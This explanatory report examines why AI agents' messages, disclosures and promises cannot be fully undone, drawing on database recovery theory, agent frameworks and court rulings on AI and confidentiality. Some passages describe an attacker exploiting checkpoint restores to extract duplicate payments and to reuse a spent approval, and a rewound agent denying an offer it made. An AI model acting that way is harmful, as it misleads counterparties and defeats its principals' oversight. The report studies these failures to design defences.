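# Why AI agents' messages, disclosures and promises are hard to undo

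## What does it mean to say that an agent's action can be undone?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by calling software tools, with some freedom to choose which calls to make. A tool call is a request from the agent to a program, for example to edit a file or send an email. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Definitions otherwise vary. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), written by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, describes systems that plan, decide and act over several steps towards a user's goal. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, counts as an agent any AI system with tools that let it act.

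Organisations often decide how much freedom to give an agent by asking whether they could undo its actions. The answer is usually clear for a file with a saved earlier version. The question is much harder to answer once the agent has sent a message, disclosed a fact or made a promise, because some of the effects are then on people and systems that the organisation does not control.

Tools also make an agent's mistakes different from a chatbot's. A reader who notices a chatbot's wrong answer can discard it, and nothing outside the conversation has changed. An agent may mistakenly delete a record, submit a form or send a message. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, point out that the effects of such mistakes can persist whatever the agent does next. They add that in a task with many steps, an early irreversible action also leaves fewer corrections available later.

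So the principal has to decide in advance which actions the agent may take alone. A common way is to sort actions into autonomy tiers, which determine whether the agent may act alone, must notify someone, or must ask first. An approval gate is the point where the agent must stop until a person allows the action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without a user's involvement. Autonomy in this sense differs from power, so an agent with dozens of powerful tools has little autonomy if it asks before every use. An agent that runs calculations in the background all day without supervision has a great deal.

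Dayos, an automation company whose case IMDA describes, sorted its internal IT tickets into tiers before it let an agent handle any. It scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets, access requests and status inquiries, which make up 60% of all tickets, without an engineer. The only checks on these are a confirmation by the user and a regular audit of a sample. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which includes security changes and production deployments.

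### Why reversibility became the usual test

Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that reversibility matters because it "converts an error into a cost". If the principal can undo a mistake, they lose the time it takes to undo it, and an agent that is sometimes wrong may still be worth having. Ghanem writes about software security, where he assigns each action a level of autonomy based on five criteria: reversibility (which he calls the most important), the severity of the consequence, the time available for review, the existence of an independent check, and exposure to an adversary.

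The alternative, having a person approve every action, scales badly. Anthropic estimated that 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones, probably in part because approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, also tend to stop approving each action as they gain experience. New users let the agent run with every action approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session the share is above 40%. It therefore seems sensible to reserve human attention for actions that nobody can undo.

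Reversibility is also useful because a principal can assess it before the agent runs. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as a property of the action that depends on what the tool does and how practical it is to roll back, not on who authorised the call. A manager's approval makes a bad email less likely, but it doesn't help anyone retract the email once it is sent.

Anthropic found that only 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls sampled from its public interface appeared irreversible, or about 8,000 calls. If that figure is right, a rule requiring approval for irreversible actions would interrupt very little. However, Claude itself classified the calls, from the context of single calls, and could not always tell a real action from a simulated one. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and because the sample counts calls, a coding task with hundreds of small file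 edits weighs far more than a customer enquiry that ends in one reply. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, so the share could well rise as agents move from code into sales and customer service.

Official guidance also treats messages as irreversible. In the first version of its framework, from January 2026, IMDA suggested human approval for irreversible actions and listed sending communications alongside making payments and permanently deleting data. The May 2026 revision contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can easily reschedule, with one that emails external parties. Even a scheduled meeting may not be fully reversible, because moving the calendar entry does not bring back a trip that someone outside the organisation cancelled to attend.

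### Three requirements for exact restoration

A stricter definition helps here. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five reversibility classes, from no effect to irreversible, and state what must hold before anyone may call an action exactly restorable. Restoration means returning everything affected to its exact earlier state. It has three requirements:

1. A version history, or a copy made before the action, holds the earlier state in full.
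2. The principal can already write that state back without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. An outsider is any person, organisation or system that the principal does not control.

The first requirement can fail even when software has a command for reversing the action. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that held unsaved drafts, then used the browser's own command to reopen them. Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain form field, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text in an unsaved rich editor. Closing a tab can therefore be reversible or not depending on where the text was stored. The test used two synthetic drafts on a local page, so it doesn't measure how often people lose work this way.

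The second requirement is the authority to reverse the change. An audit log may record exactly what changed without giving anyone the means to change it back. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) uses an even stricter definition, under which an effect is irreversible if the software that runs the agent cannot restore the earlier state by itself. Deleting a file from a remote store outside that software's control is then irreversible, even if the store's operator keeps backups and would probably help. The principal cannot count on that help when deciding what the agent may do unsupervised.

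Even when all three requirements hold, restoring the original state can cause new damage. In another of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a text file and a second writer later changed a different paragraph. In all four variants of the test, restoring the whole file from the saved copy brought back the original bytes but erased the second writer's change. A merge that removed only the agent's edit kept the later work. If both edits fell on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file as it was. A sensible check therefore confirms both that the mistake is gone and that everyone else's later work is still there.

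### A price in a spreadsheet and the same price in an email

Suppose a supplier's agent keeps a price list in a private spreadsheet and enters €408 for a pump instead of €480. A little later, it quotes €408 to a customer by email.

The spreadsheet edit meets the requirements. The version history holds the old value, the supplier owns the file and can restore that value without asking anybody, and no outsider has opened the sheet. The supplier corrects only that cell, to avoid erasing a colleague's changes elsewhere in the sheet, and everything affected is as it was. This depends on the sheet being private. If the supplier's online shop takes its prices from that cell, and a visitor loads the page before the correction, the edit no longer meets the third requirement.

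The closest the supplier can come to undoing the email is to delete it from its sent folder. This meets the first two requirements only if we count just the supplier's own mailbox, since the supplier knows what that mailbox looked like before the message and can restore it without help. Waghmare and Sufi apply their classes more broadly, to the affected state and its consequences as well as the visible object that the action leaves behind. Here the affected state includes the customer's inbox, which the supplier cannot change, so on this stricter and better reading the second requirement fails as well.

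The third requirement fails on any reading as soon as the message arrives. Receipt by an outsider is enough to rule out exact restoration, even if the customer hasn't opened the message. This is why *Can You Undo It?* warns that "there is an undo command" is an insufficient reason to let an agent act alone. The delete command works as its makers intended, but it deletes only the supplier's copy, and the customer still has theirs.

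An email of this kind is an outbound action, meaning a tool call whose effect reaches an outsider. Posts, payments, published files and signals to another organisation's systems are also outbound actions.

### Repair without restoration

The supplier can still write again, apologise, give the correct price and perhaps offer a discount. This is compensation, a further action that makes up for an effect without erasing it. *Atomix* (2026), which describes a system for making agents' tool use more reliable, contrasts a charge that a business can refund with an email that it cannot un-send. Even the refund falls short of restoration, since the customer went some days without the money.

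Technical papers disagree on whether a second message can compensate for a mistaken one. *Task-State Governance* (2026) counts clearing an unsent draft as reversible and a mistaken notification as compensable, whereas *Atomix* treats emails as impossible to compensate. The disagreement seems to come from two different goals, which are stopping the recipient from acting on the mistake and making it as if they had never read the first message. A prompt cancellation may achieve the first goal, but nothing can achieve the second. Inconsistent terms add to the confusion. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) uses "compensation" for an inverse operation that restores the external state, which this report calls "restoration", and concedes that no such operation exists for a sent email.

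Waghmare and Sufi count an action as compensation only if its cost is bounded and knowable and the principal accepts any difference that remains. In their example of a harmless difference, creating and then deleting a table with automatic numbering in the database program SQLite leaves behind an empty internal table, which few principals would mind. The principal's acceptance is a weaker safeguard for outbound actions, because the remaining difference often affects an outsider instead. For example, the supplier may be content with an apology and a corrected price while the customer is not.

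Whether an action can be undone is also separate from how severe it is. An agent that tells one customer about another customer's small discount may cause only brief embarrassment, but the customer who was told will still know about it. An agent that wipes a production database does far more damage, yet a tested backup may restore every row. Even then, the hours when nobody could use the database are lost. Waghmare and Sufi therefore don't treat reversibility as a measure of severity, because an action that someone can reverse may still do serious harm first.

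A framework can easily score severity and reversibility separately and then merge them. The Dayos tiers run from low severity and full reversibility, through moderate severity and partial reversibility, to high severity and limited reversibility, so a slight but permanent effect has no obvious place. Ghanem's rule handles this case better. When there is time for an informed review, it requires approval for any action with a severe consequence or low reversibility. But another part of the rule permits supervised autonomy for an action that misses only one condition for full autonomy, and a trivial email could fall under both parts.

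### Four ways in which an outbound action escapes undo

The third requirement covers several different things that can happen once an action reaches an outsider. In the case of the €408 email there are four:

- Someone knows. The customer has information that it did not have before, which makes the email a disclosure whether or not anyone intended one.
- Someone relies. The customer turns down a rival's offer of €430 because it believed the email; reliance is whatever a party does, or gives up, because it believed a statement.
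- Someone is bound. The quoted price may be a commitment, a statement that gives the customer grounds to expect a fixed term, and IMDA names contracts and sales among the obligations that make a change hard to reverse.
- Another system acts. The customer's purchasing software reads the price and places an order, and its payment software settles the bill, in a cascade where no person decides anything in between.

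These effects can occur together or separately, and the same correction does not work equally well on all of them. If a customer reads the price and does nothing, a second email an hour later prevents any reliance, but the customer still knows that the supplier once quoted €408. Purchasing software, however, may place an order before any person has opened the first email, and the second then arrives after the order.

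## Why can software not roll back what it has already sent?

Database designers met this problem decades before AI agents existed. A bank transfer, for example, takes money out of one account and adds it to another, and the money must not go missing if the computer fails between the two steps. Designers solved this with the transaction, a group of steps that either all take effect or none do. When a transaction completes, it commits, and its results become permanent. If something goes wrong before then, it aborts, and the system reverses the steps it had already carried out.

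A system can roll back its own changes because it logs the old value each time it changes a record. To abort, it works backward through the log and restores those values. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) compares the log to the string that Theseus unrolled in the Labyrinth. The string let him retrace his steps to the entrance but didn't undo his killing of the Minotaur, just as a log can't undo the sending of a message.

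Gray called an action "protected" if the system can undo it and must be able to. Changing a database record is one example. He called an action "real" if nobody can undo it, and gave operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings as examples. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, he added drilling a hole in metal and firing a missile.

Gray listed ordinary message operations as protected, probably because he had in mind messages inside a system that hides them from everyone else until the transaction commits. The system can discard a message while it still holds it. But an email in a customer's inbox fits his definition of a real action.

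His rule was to delay real actions. The system writes each one on a list and carries it out only after the transaction has committed and can no longer be aborted. For example, a cash machine run this way pays out last. Each action has a sequence number, so if the computer crashes partway through the list, it can skip the actions it has already done.

Hiding unfinished work also protects other transactions that might read it. If a transaction aborts after another has read a value it wrote, the system has to undo the second transaction too, and that one may already have committed. Gray describes an earlier proposal to record who had used which value, so that a correction could reach all of them. The expected overhead deterred most people, and one researcher showed that the records grow exponentially. Outside a database, such records usually don't exist. A supplier that emails a customer the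 wrong price doesn't know whom the customer has forwarded it to.

### When the task cannot wait

Delaying real actions until the end works only if the task doesn't need an answer from an outsider along the way. Gray's own counterexample is a travel agency that books flights, a car and hotel rooms for one trip. The agency can't hold all its requests until it has settled the trip, because it has to know which flights are available before it can choose a hotel. The airline treats each booking as complete. If the customer cancels the trip, the agency has to cancel with each company.

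Gray called such a cancellation a compensating transaction. He suggested that every step should leave a note of how to compensate for it. As a last resort, the compensation could be a request for human help.

In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) turned this into a general method. Their main concern was speed, because a long transaction holds on to parts of the database and makes shorter ones wait. A saga divides the long transaction into a sequence of short ones, each of which commits immediately and has its own compensating transaction. If the third step fails, the system runs the compensation for the second and then for the first. The database guarantees that either every step succeeds or the compensations amend the completed steps.

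The drawback is that other people can see and act on each step before the saga is over. Suppose the travel agency books a hotel's last room on Monday and cancels on Wednesday. The cancellation frees the room, but a guest whom the hotel turned away on Tuesday has booked somewhere else. The database still records the compensation as successful. Likewise, if the compensating step is a correction email, that step is complete once the email is sent, whatever the customer did in the meantime.

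### Checkpoint, send, crash, restore, send again

Software that runs agents often saves checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state that it can return to after a failure. Suppose a customer asks a supplier's agent for a price on ten pumps, and the agent may decide the discount:

1. At 10:00 the software saves a checkpoint. The agent has read the request but hasn't answered.
2. At 10:01 the agent emails an offer of €460 per pump.
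3. At 10:02 the server crashes, before it has saved another checkpoint.
4. At 10:03 the software restores the 10:00 checkpoint, which contains a request and no reply.
5. At 10:04 the agent answers the request again, this time with an offer of €450.

The customer now has two offers, and the agent has a record of only one. The agent wrote again because the restore worked correctly and brought back the exact 10:00 state.

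Researchers who study crash recovery call this the output commit problem. A system may release output to the outside world only when it will never need to return to a state before that output. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats duplicated agent payments as a case of this problem and, for the problem itself, cites a 2002 survey of rollback-recovery protocols by Elnozahy and colleagues.

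The supplier could follow the rule by saving a checkpoint after the agent writes the email but before the server sends it. After a crash, the software would then reuse the finished €460 offer instead of generating a new one. But the server might crash after sending the email and before recording that it was sent. The restored software can't determine whether the customer has the offer. If it sends the email again, the customer may get two copies, and if it doesn't, the customer may get none.

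Programmers usually put a unique reference on each request so that the receiver can recognise a repeat and ignore it. Gray's sequence numbers serve the same purpose. The method depends on the sender using the same reference when it repeats a request, which ordinary software does reliably but a language model may not.

Zheng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to pay Bob $500. The agent makes up a reference, and the bank transfers the money. To confirm receipt, the agent contacts a service that Bob controls, which returns a malformed response that crashes the agent. The software restores a checkpoint from before the payment, and the agent pays again with a new reference. The bank treats this as a new payment, so Bob now has $1,000. He can repeat this until someone notices.

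In a test of this with Claude Code, running on the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank, all ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten runs without one did. The result shows that the restore caused the duplicates, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use, because the experimenters chose to place the checkpoint just before the payment. An obvious remedy for payments would be to have ordinary software generate the reference and save it in the checkpoint, but a reference number wouldn't make a customer's inbox discard a second, differently worded offer.

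A restore can also give an agent back a permission it has already used. In another test, the agent had a single-use approval to delete one customer's data. After the deletion, the experimenters restored the agent to a point when it still held the approval and told it to delete a different customer's data. The server allowed the second deletion in both attempts when it checked only that the approval was genuine, but refused it every time when it kept its own list of used approvals.

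Both remedies keep the record they rely on outside the state that the restore rewinds. Zheng and colleagues propose logging every irreversible tool call this way. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the logged one, return the old result if the two mean the same thing, and block the new call if they differ. They haven't built this yet, and the second model could misjudge a call.

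### How often do agent frameworks repeat completed work?

Zheng and colleagues found complaints about tool side effects in all 12 of the agent frameworks they surveyed, including one where users reported that emails were sent again. These complaints don't show how common the fault is, and some may come from mistakes in users' own code. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five frameworks directly, using fixed test programs instead of a language model, so any repeated action came from the framework.

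LangGraph, one of the five, didn't repeat completed tasks when it resumed after a planned pause, but it did repeat recorded work after Khan killed the process. According to CrewAI's documentation, a restore continues without re-running completed work, but Khan found that it re-ran completed steps. Developers who use LlamaIndex Workflows are told to make earlier steps safe to repeat, which is reasonable advice for a database query but of little use for an email to a customer. An agent may therefore start sending duplicates when a developer moves it to another framework, even if its own code hasn't changed.

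Khan also tested what happens when several processes at once resume the same paused run, such as one waiting for a person to approve a message. In 36 of 40 test configurations, every process carried out the approved action, so with five processes, one approval would send the email five times. Khan fixed this with a shared record in which one process claims the approval before anything runs, and the software refuses the others. He is the sole author, his test code was not yet public, and he makes no claim about how often these faults occur in practice.

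### The agent's context and the rest of the world

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's state into its context and whatever the agent has changed in the world. The context is the instructions, reasoning and tool results that the model works from. Because the context is only data, the software can always cut it back to an earlier point, but it can reverse changes to the world only when the tools allow it.

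Zhai and colleagues use this division to work out what an agent should do when a user changes the instructions halfway through a task. To adapt, the agent may have to compensate for earlier actions and throw away work. Under their assumptions, it keeps the combined loss smallest by going back to just before the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and has no exact inverse. Going back further discards good work without any benefit. In 1,008 runs on simulated tasks, an agent that followed this rule did about as well as one that started over, and it wasted 14.6 times fewer steps.

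The rule reduces wasted work, but it can't remove the burden of compensation. Zhai and colleagues argue that no planner or model can, because that burden depends on the actions already taken. Their proof follows almost directly from their definitions, under which an irreversible action is one with no acceptable compensation.

Rewinding an agent's context may even make things worse. Suppose an operator notices that the supplier's agent has quoted €408 for a €480 pump, and rewinds the agent to before the quote. When the customer writes back to accept, the agent has no record of the offer and may deny having made it, even though the customer has it in writing. So after a rewind, the agent needs an up-to-date account of what it has already sent, even if the reasoning behind it is gone.

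*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information from one task to the next, similarly calls for every external commitment to remain traceable to the stored information that authorised it. If an agent made an offer because of a false entry in its memory, deleting the entry should bring the offer to someone's attention. Few systems seem close to meeting this standard. The survey coded 435 works and found that research concentrates more on storing and retrieving information than on governing or recovering it. It describes rollback as the rarest capability. The collection isn't exhaustive, and it measures what researchers study, so commercial products may do better or worse.

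### Holding messages back until someone can check the whole task

Gray's advice to delay real actions still works for many of the tasks people give agents. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that applies it to everything an agent does in one task. The agent edits a private copy of its files, and the system holds its messages in an outbox until it has checked all the changes and messages together. If they pass, the system updates the real files and sends the messages. If they don't, it discards both.

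Checking each tool call separately can miss mistakes that are visible only across several steps. In one example, an agent investigating a computer outage reads logs that contain an access key, summarises them, and prepares a message to colleagues. Reading logs and telling colleagues about an outage are both normal, but the summary may carry the key in an altered form that a filter looking for the exact key would miss. Cordon records which earlier results the agent used to produce each new one, so its check can follow the path from the log to the message.

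Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks, each of which led the unprotected agent to violate a policy. Defences modelled on existing products and methods stopped 14 violations, missed 26, and detected the other five only afterwards, while Cordon stopped all 45. The same team designed the system, the tasks and the versions of the rival defences, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Cordon slowed the average task from 26 seconds to 31 when the experimenters approved every risky step. On two standard sets of harmless tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it.

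Cordon also can't take back a message it has released. If a crash leaves it unclear whether a message went out, the system resends it only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, it records the case for later review, which avoids duplicates but means that some messages may go unsent.

Holding messages back has two further limits, and neither is specific to Cordon. First, an agent that negotiates has to send each offer before it can learn the reply, just as Gray's travel agency had to contact the airline, so each message has to be checked before anyone knows how the conversation will end. Second, the delay helps only if the check catches the mistake. The supplier's agent took its €408 from the supplier's own price list and sent it to a customer who was entitled to a quote, so a check on secrets and permissions would not have flagged it. Mail products that hold each message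 briefly so that the sender can cancel it have the same limit, since the sender first has to notice the error.

### A penalty for irreversible change, and why it can miss a disclosure

Some researchers have tried to make agents avoid irreversible effects without anyone listing the effects in advance. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, worked on agents that learn by collecting reward. At each step they subtract a penalty, so the agent receives

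r − β · d(s; s′)

where r is the reward for the task, β sets how much the penalty matters, and d measures how far the actual state s has moved from a baseline state s′. The baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing on its last step.

A simple penalty would ask only whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. But then breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred, because either makes the baseline unreachable. Krakovna and colleagues instead ask how many states the agent has put out of reach:

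d(s; s′) = (1/N) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

N is the number of possible states, and the sum runs over every state x. R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s, which in the simplest version is the highest probability with which the agent could ever get from s to x. The penalty is the average loss of reachability. The max ensures that gaining access to new states doesn't cancel out losing access to others.

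The choice of baseline mattered as much as the formula. When the researchers compared the world with its starting state, an agent in a simulated restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a person couldn't eat it. When they compared it with a world in which the agent had never acted, an agent rescued a vase from a belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back to break. Comparing it with a world in which the agent had skipped only its last action, and including delayed effects, avoided both problems in these small grid worlds.

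Their examples are vases, boxes and sushi, but the formula also applies to an email. Suppose the supplier's mailbox either is empty or holds a message with the price, and the customer either knows the price or doesn't. The agent can save a draft, send it, and delete any copy in its own mailbox. That makes four states:

| Supplier's mailbox | Does the customer know? | Reachable before sending | Reachable after sending |
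|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | No | Yes | No |
| Holds a message | No | Yes, by saving a draft | No |
| Holds a message | Yes | Yes, by sending | Yes |
| Empty | Yes | Yes, by sending and deleting | Yes |

Sending the email puts two of the four states out of reach, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. If the designer models only the mailbox, there are just two states, empty and not empty. The agent can still reach both after sending, because it can delete its own copy, so the penalty is 0. The formula is correct in both cases, but the smaller model doesn't represent the disclosure.

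The designer could add to the model what other people know, but the number of states soon becomes unmanageable. Ten customers and ten facts give 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of who knows what. Krakovna and colleagues concede that nobody can compute the exact measure for anything much more complex than a grid world. Their agents also learned which states were reachable by observing transitions, and an agent can't observe whether a customer has read, believed or forgotten a price.

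Even a complete model would give strange results without information about how much each fact matters. In the four-state example, the penalty stays at 0.5 if we replace the price of a pump with a patient's diagnosis, because each is a single fact that someone either knows or doesn't. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value most, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. Those people would then have to judge how much it matters that a particular person doesn't know a particular fact.

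## What is lost when information is disclosed?

What a principal loses through a disclosure depends on the information, who receives it and what they can do with it. A supplier loses little if a customer learns the list price of a pump, which the supplier tells everyone. It loses more if the customer learns the lowest price the supplier would accept, because the customer can use that to bargain in its next email.

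### Why deleting the message does not end the disclosure

Suppose a supplier's agent offers a customer ten pumps at €480 each, though the supplier would accept €430. The agent mistakenly leaves an internal note with the lower price in an email to the customer. The supplier notices ten minutes later and asks the customer to delete the email.

The customer may sincerely agree to delete the email, but it can delete only the copies it finds, and others may remain in its backups or on an employee's phone. The buyer who read the note will probably remember €430. Even if she forgets the figure, she may already have concluded that this supplier will lower its price by about 10%, and she can use that when negotiating the next order. She may also have forwarded the email to a colleague, who has not agreed to delete it.

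Sometimes nobody involved knows what copies exist. An agent that runs on an AI service can disclose a file just by reading it, because the service's provider is usually an outsider. Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, reports on a trademark suit that Airbnb brought against Alan Tillman, who represented himself. Tillman kept Airbnb's confidential files on his own hard drive and let Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, read them while it worked on his case. He argued that he had uploaded nothing.

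In December 2026, a magistrate judge held that giving the AI tool access to the files amounted to submitting them to it. The court's protective order, which set the secrecy rules for the case, allowed this only if Tillman first certified several safeguards in writing, including that he could delete all the confidential information from the tool. Tillman said he could erase his own folder and the saved outputs, but could not certify what the provider's retention and backup systems did. The judge ordered him to move the files out of reach of his AI tools, which prevents further reading but doesn't remove any copy the provider already holds.

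The ruling shows that a disclosure can occur without any outbound message for a person to approve. However, it interprets the word "submit" in only one protective order, so it doesn't establish that every agent with access to a folder has disclosed its contents.

### What a message discloses besides its text

In July 2026, a user of the social network X wrote that they had asked ChatGPT to email three lawyers for quotes, then found all three in one email thread. The account is unverified, but the mistake is easy to make, and it shows two different things that a message can disclose.

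The lawyers learned about the user's legal problem from the text of the email. The user had to disclose that to get a quote, and three separate emails would have disclosed it too. But because the email went to all three lawyers on one thread, each could also see who the other two were. A lawyer who sees two rivals may quote a lower price, or may decide that the job isn't worth competing for. If one of them replies to everyone with a quote, the other two learn the price. Some buyers deliberately tell bidders about the competition, so the single thread wasn't necessarily harmful, but the choice should have been the user's.

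The timing of a message can also disclose information. If the email goes out at 23:40 on the night before a court deadline, the lawyers may guess that the client is desperate, even if the text doesn't mention the deadline. Answering every offer within seconds may suggest that an agent's principal is keen to close the deal.

Finally, asking a question can disclose a plan. Asking what a divorce lawyer charges suggests that somebody is considering a divorce. A company that asks a manufacturer for the price of 10,000 small batteries reveals something about a product it may not have announced.

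These routes need different checks. A filter that searches the text for secrets would have approved the email to the three lawyers, because the extra disclosure was in the address line. Sending each lawyer a separate email would have prevented it. Scheduling a message to go out later can hide urgency, but it also delays the answer. Rewording a question can't hide that it was asked, so the principal has to decide whether to ask that recipient at all, or to ask through somebody else.

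Courts sometimes separate the text from the facts around it too. The law firm Crowell's list of rulings on AI and legal confidentiality (2026) includes *Morgan v. V2X*, a Colorado case from March 2026. The court held that the law could protect a plaintiff's AI-assisted work on his or her own case, but it still ordered the plaintiff to name the AI tool because nobody had shown that the name would reveal any strategy. In the divorce example, by contrast, the recipient's name reveals almost everything.

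### Which information keeps its value after exposure?

Once someone has the information, the damage depends on whether its owner can replace it, and on how long it stays useful to others.

| Information | What its owner loses | How long the loss lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A password | Control of an account | Until the owner replaces it, unless an intruder has used it first |
| A negotiating limit | Bargaining power against one counterparty | Usually until the negotiation ends |
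| A medical diagnosis | Control over who knows | Possibly for life |
| An unpublished invention | The chance of a patent, in some countries | Permanently |
| A date that will soon be public | A head start | Until the announcement |

A disclosed negotiating limit is harder to replace than a disclosed password, because a new limit works only if the other side believes it. Suppose the customer in the pump example would pay up to €470. If neither side knew the other's limit, they might settle halfway, at €450. A customer who knows the supplier's limit is €430 can offer that and wait, which costs the supplier €20 per pump, or €200 on the order. The supplier can announce a new limit of €445, but the customer has little reason to believe it.

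A diagnosis is different again, because the patient and the doctor can use it just as well after a disclosure. The harm comes from what a recipient might do with it, so the same disclosure may help the patient if it reaches a second doctor and lose them a job if it reaches an employer. The patient can't exchange the diagnosis for a new one, and the harm may come years later.

When the disclosed information is a date, the loss depends mostly on how early it is disclosed. If a company plans to announce a product on 1 November, a leak on 31 October gives competitors one day to respond before the announcement, while a leak on 1 August gives them three months.

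When an invention is disclosed, its owner may lose the legal right to stop others from making it. The invention still works as well as before, and the owner may still sell it.

### Trade secrets and patents

A trade secret is business information that gives its owner an advantage over competitors who don't have it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court explained what happens to a trade secret when it is disclosed. Monsanto had to give the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health, safety and environmental data to register its pesticides. The company sued over a law that let the EPA use such data when assessing competitors' products and disclose some of the data to the public.

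The Court held that trade secrets can be property. But if an owner discloses a secret to people who have no obligation to protect it, the property right is "extinguished". Monsanto could still use its data after the EPA disclosed it, for example to develop new products. The Court considered this irrelevant, because the right was valuable only as long as competitors lacked the data.

The outcome depended on what the government had promised. Between October 1972 and September 1978, the law explicitly guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies had marked as trade secrets. If the EPA broke that guarantee, the government would owe compensation for any loss that the law's own payment scheme didn't cover. Data that Monsanto submitted before or after that period had no such guarantee. Even where Monsanto might have a claim, the Court wouldn't block the disclosure in advance, because the company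 could sue for money afterwards, although money wouldn't make the data secret again.

The legal effect of sending an attachment therefore depends on who receives it. An agent can send a secret to a contractor who has signed a confidentiality agreement without ending the owner's right to it, but sending the same secret to a prospective customer who has signed nothing may end that right. The agent can't tell from an email address whether the recipient has signed an agreement. Monsanto submitted its data deliberately, however, so the case doesn't settle what happens when software sends a secret by mistake.

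Patent law can be stricter still. A European patent requires an invention that is new on the filing date, and an invention isn't new if someone has already made it available to the public in writing, in speech, by use or in any other way. The European Patent Office (EPO, 1999) calls novelty an absolute condition and notes that European law has no grace period for inventors who disclose first. According to the patent attorneys at Dehns, the "public" can be any person with no obligation to keep the invention confidential.

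US patent law allows more time. Section 102(b)(1) disregards an inventor's own disclosure if the application follows within one year. Suppose the pump supplier has designed a new seal, and on 1 March its agent emails a full description to a possible distributor who has not signed a confidentiality agreement. The company notices the mistake and files for patents on 2 March. That is one day too late for a European patent, but the company could have filed in the United States as late as 1 March of the following year.

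In Europe, a disclosure destroys novelty only if a single source clearly discloses the invention to a skilled person, according to the EPO's *Patentability*, a chapter of its guide for applicants. An email that mentions a "longer-lasting seal" without explaining it probably wouldn't destroy novelty. The chapter also describes an exception for disclosures made less than six months before filing, if they result from an evident abuse against the applicant or from display at certain exhibitions. The company might qualify if a distributor published the seal in breach of a confidentiality agreement, but probably not if its own agent disclosed it by mistake.

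### Legal privilege and the *Heppner* ruling

Attorney-client privilege lets a client withhold some communications with their own lawyer from the other side in a case. In US federal courts, it covers communications made to get or give legal advice, if the client and lawyer intend to keep them confidential and do so.

In 2025, Bradley Heppner, an executive under investigation for fraud, used Claude to prepare reports on how he might defend himself. His lawyers had not told him to. FBI agents later seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges, which Heppner claimed were privileged. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) rejected the claim. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, that Heppner had not sought legal advice from it, and that the exchanges were not confidential. Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it collected their inputs and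 Claude's outputs, used them for training, and might disclose them to third parties, including government authorities.

Most of the ruling therefore concerns documents that were never privileged. A footnote covers the loss of privilege. Heppner's lawyers had suggested that some of what he typed came from their advice to him. Rakoff replied that even if this information was privileged, Heppner waived the privilege when he shared it with Claude and Anthropic, just as if he had told any other third party.

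*AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Venable, argues that the decision does not establish that using AI automatically waives privilege. Judge Rakoff left open the possibility that Claude might count as a lawyer's agent if a lawyer had directed the client to use it. He also relied on the terms of one service, and that part of his reasoning could be weaker where a contract promises confidentiality.

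Work-product protection, which covers material people prepare for a lawsuit, is separate from attorney-client privilege and harder to lose. On the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused, in *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), to make a plaintiff who was representing herself hand over records of her ChatGPT use. He held that a party waives work-product protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary, or in a way that is likely to reach one, and he called AI programs "tools, not persons". But he also cited the usual rule that a voluntary disclosure to a third party waives attorney-client privilege. The same chat could therefore waive attorney-client privilege but not work-product protection.

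The two judges differ more over who can create work product. Rakoff limited the protection to material that lawyers or their agents prepare, or that reveals a lawyer's strategy, while the Michigan court let a plaintiff without a lawyer claim it for herself. By May 2026, Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026) had described an emerging split among federal courts. In October, according to Crowell, a Florida court held that the protection can apply without a lawyer's direction, but that the party must support the claim for each document.

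McGuireWoods' *Attorney-Client Privilege/Work Product Case Summary Database* quotes a test from a 1981 appeal that is easier to apply to agents. The test is whether the lawyer can still reasonably expect to limit the future use of the material. Before an agent sends anything, its principal can ask whether they could still reasonably expect to limit how the recipient uses it.

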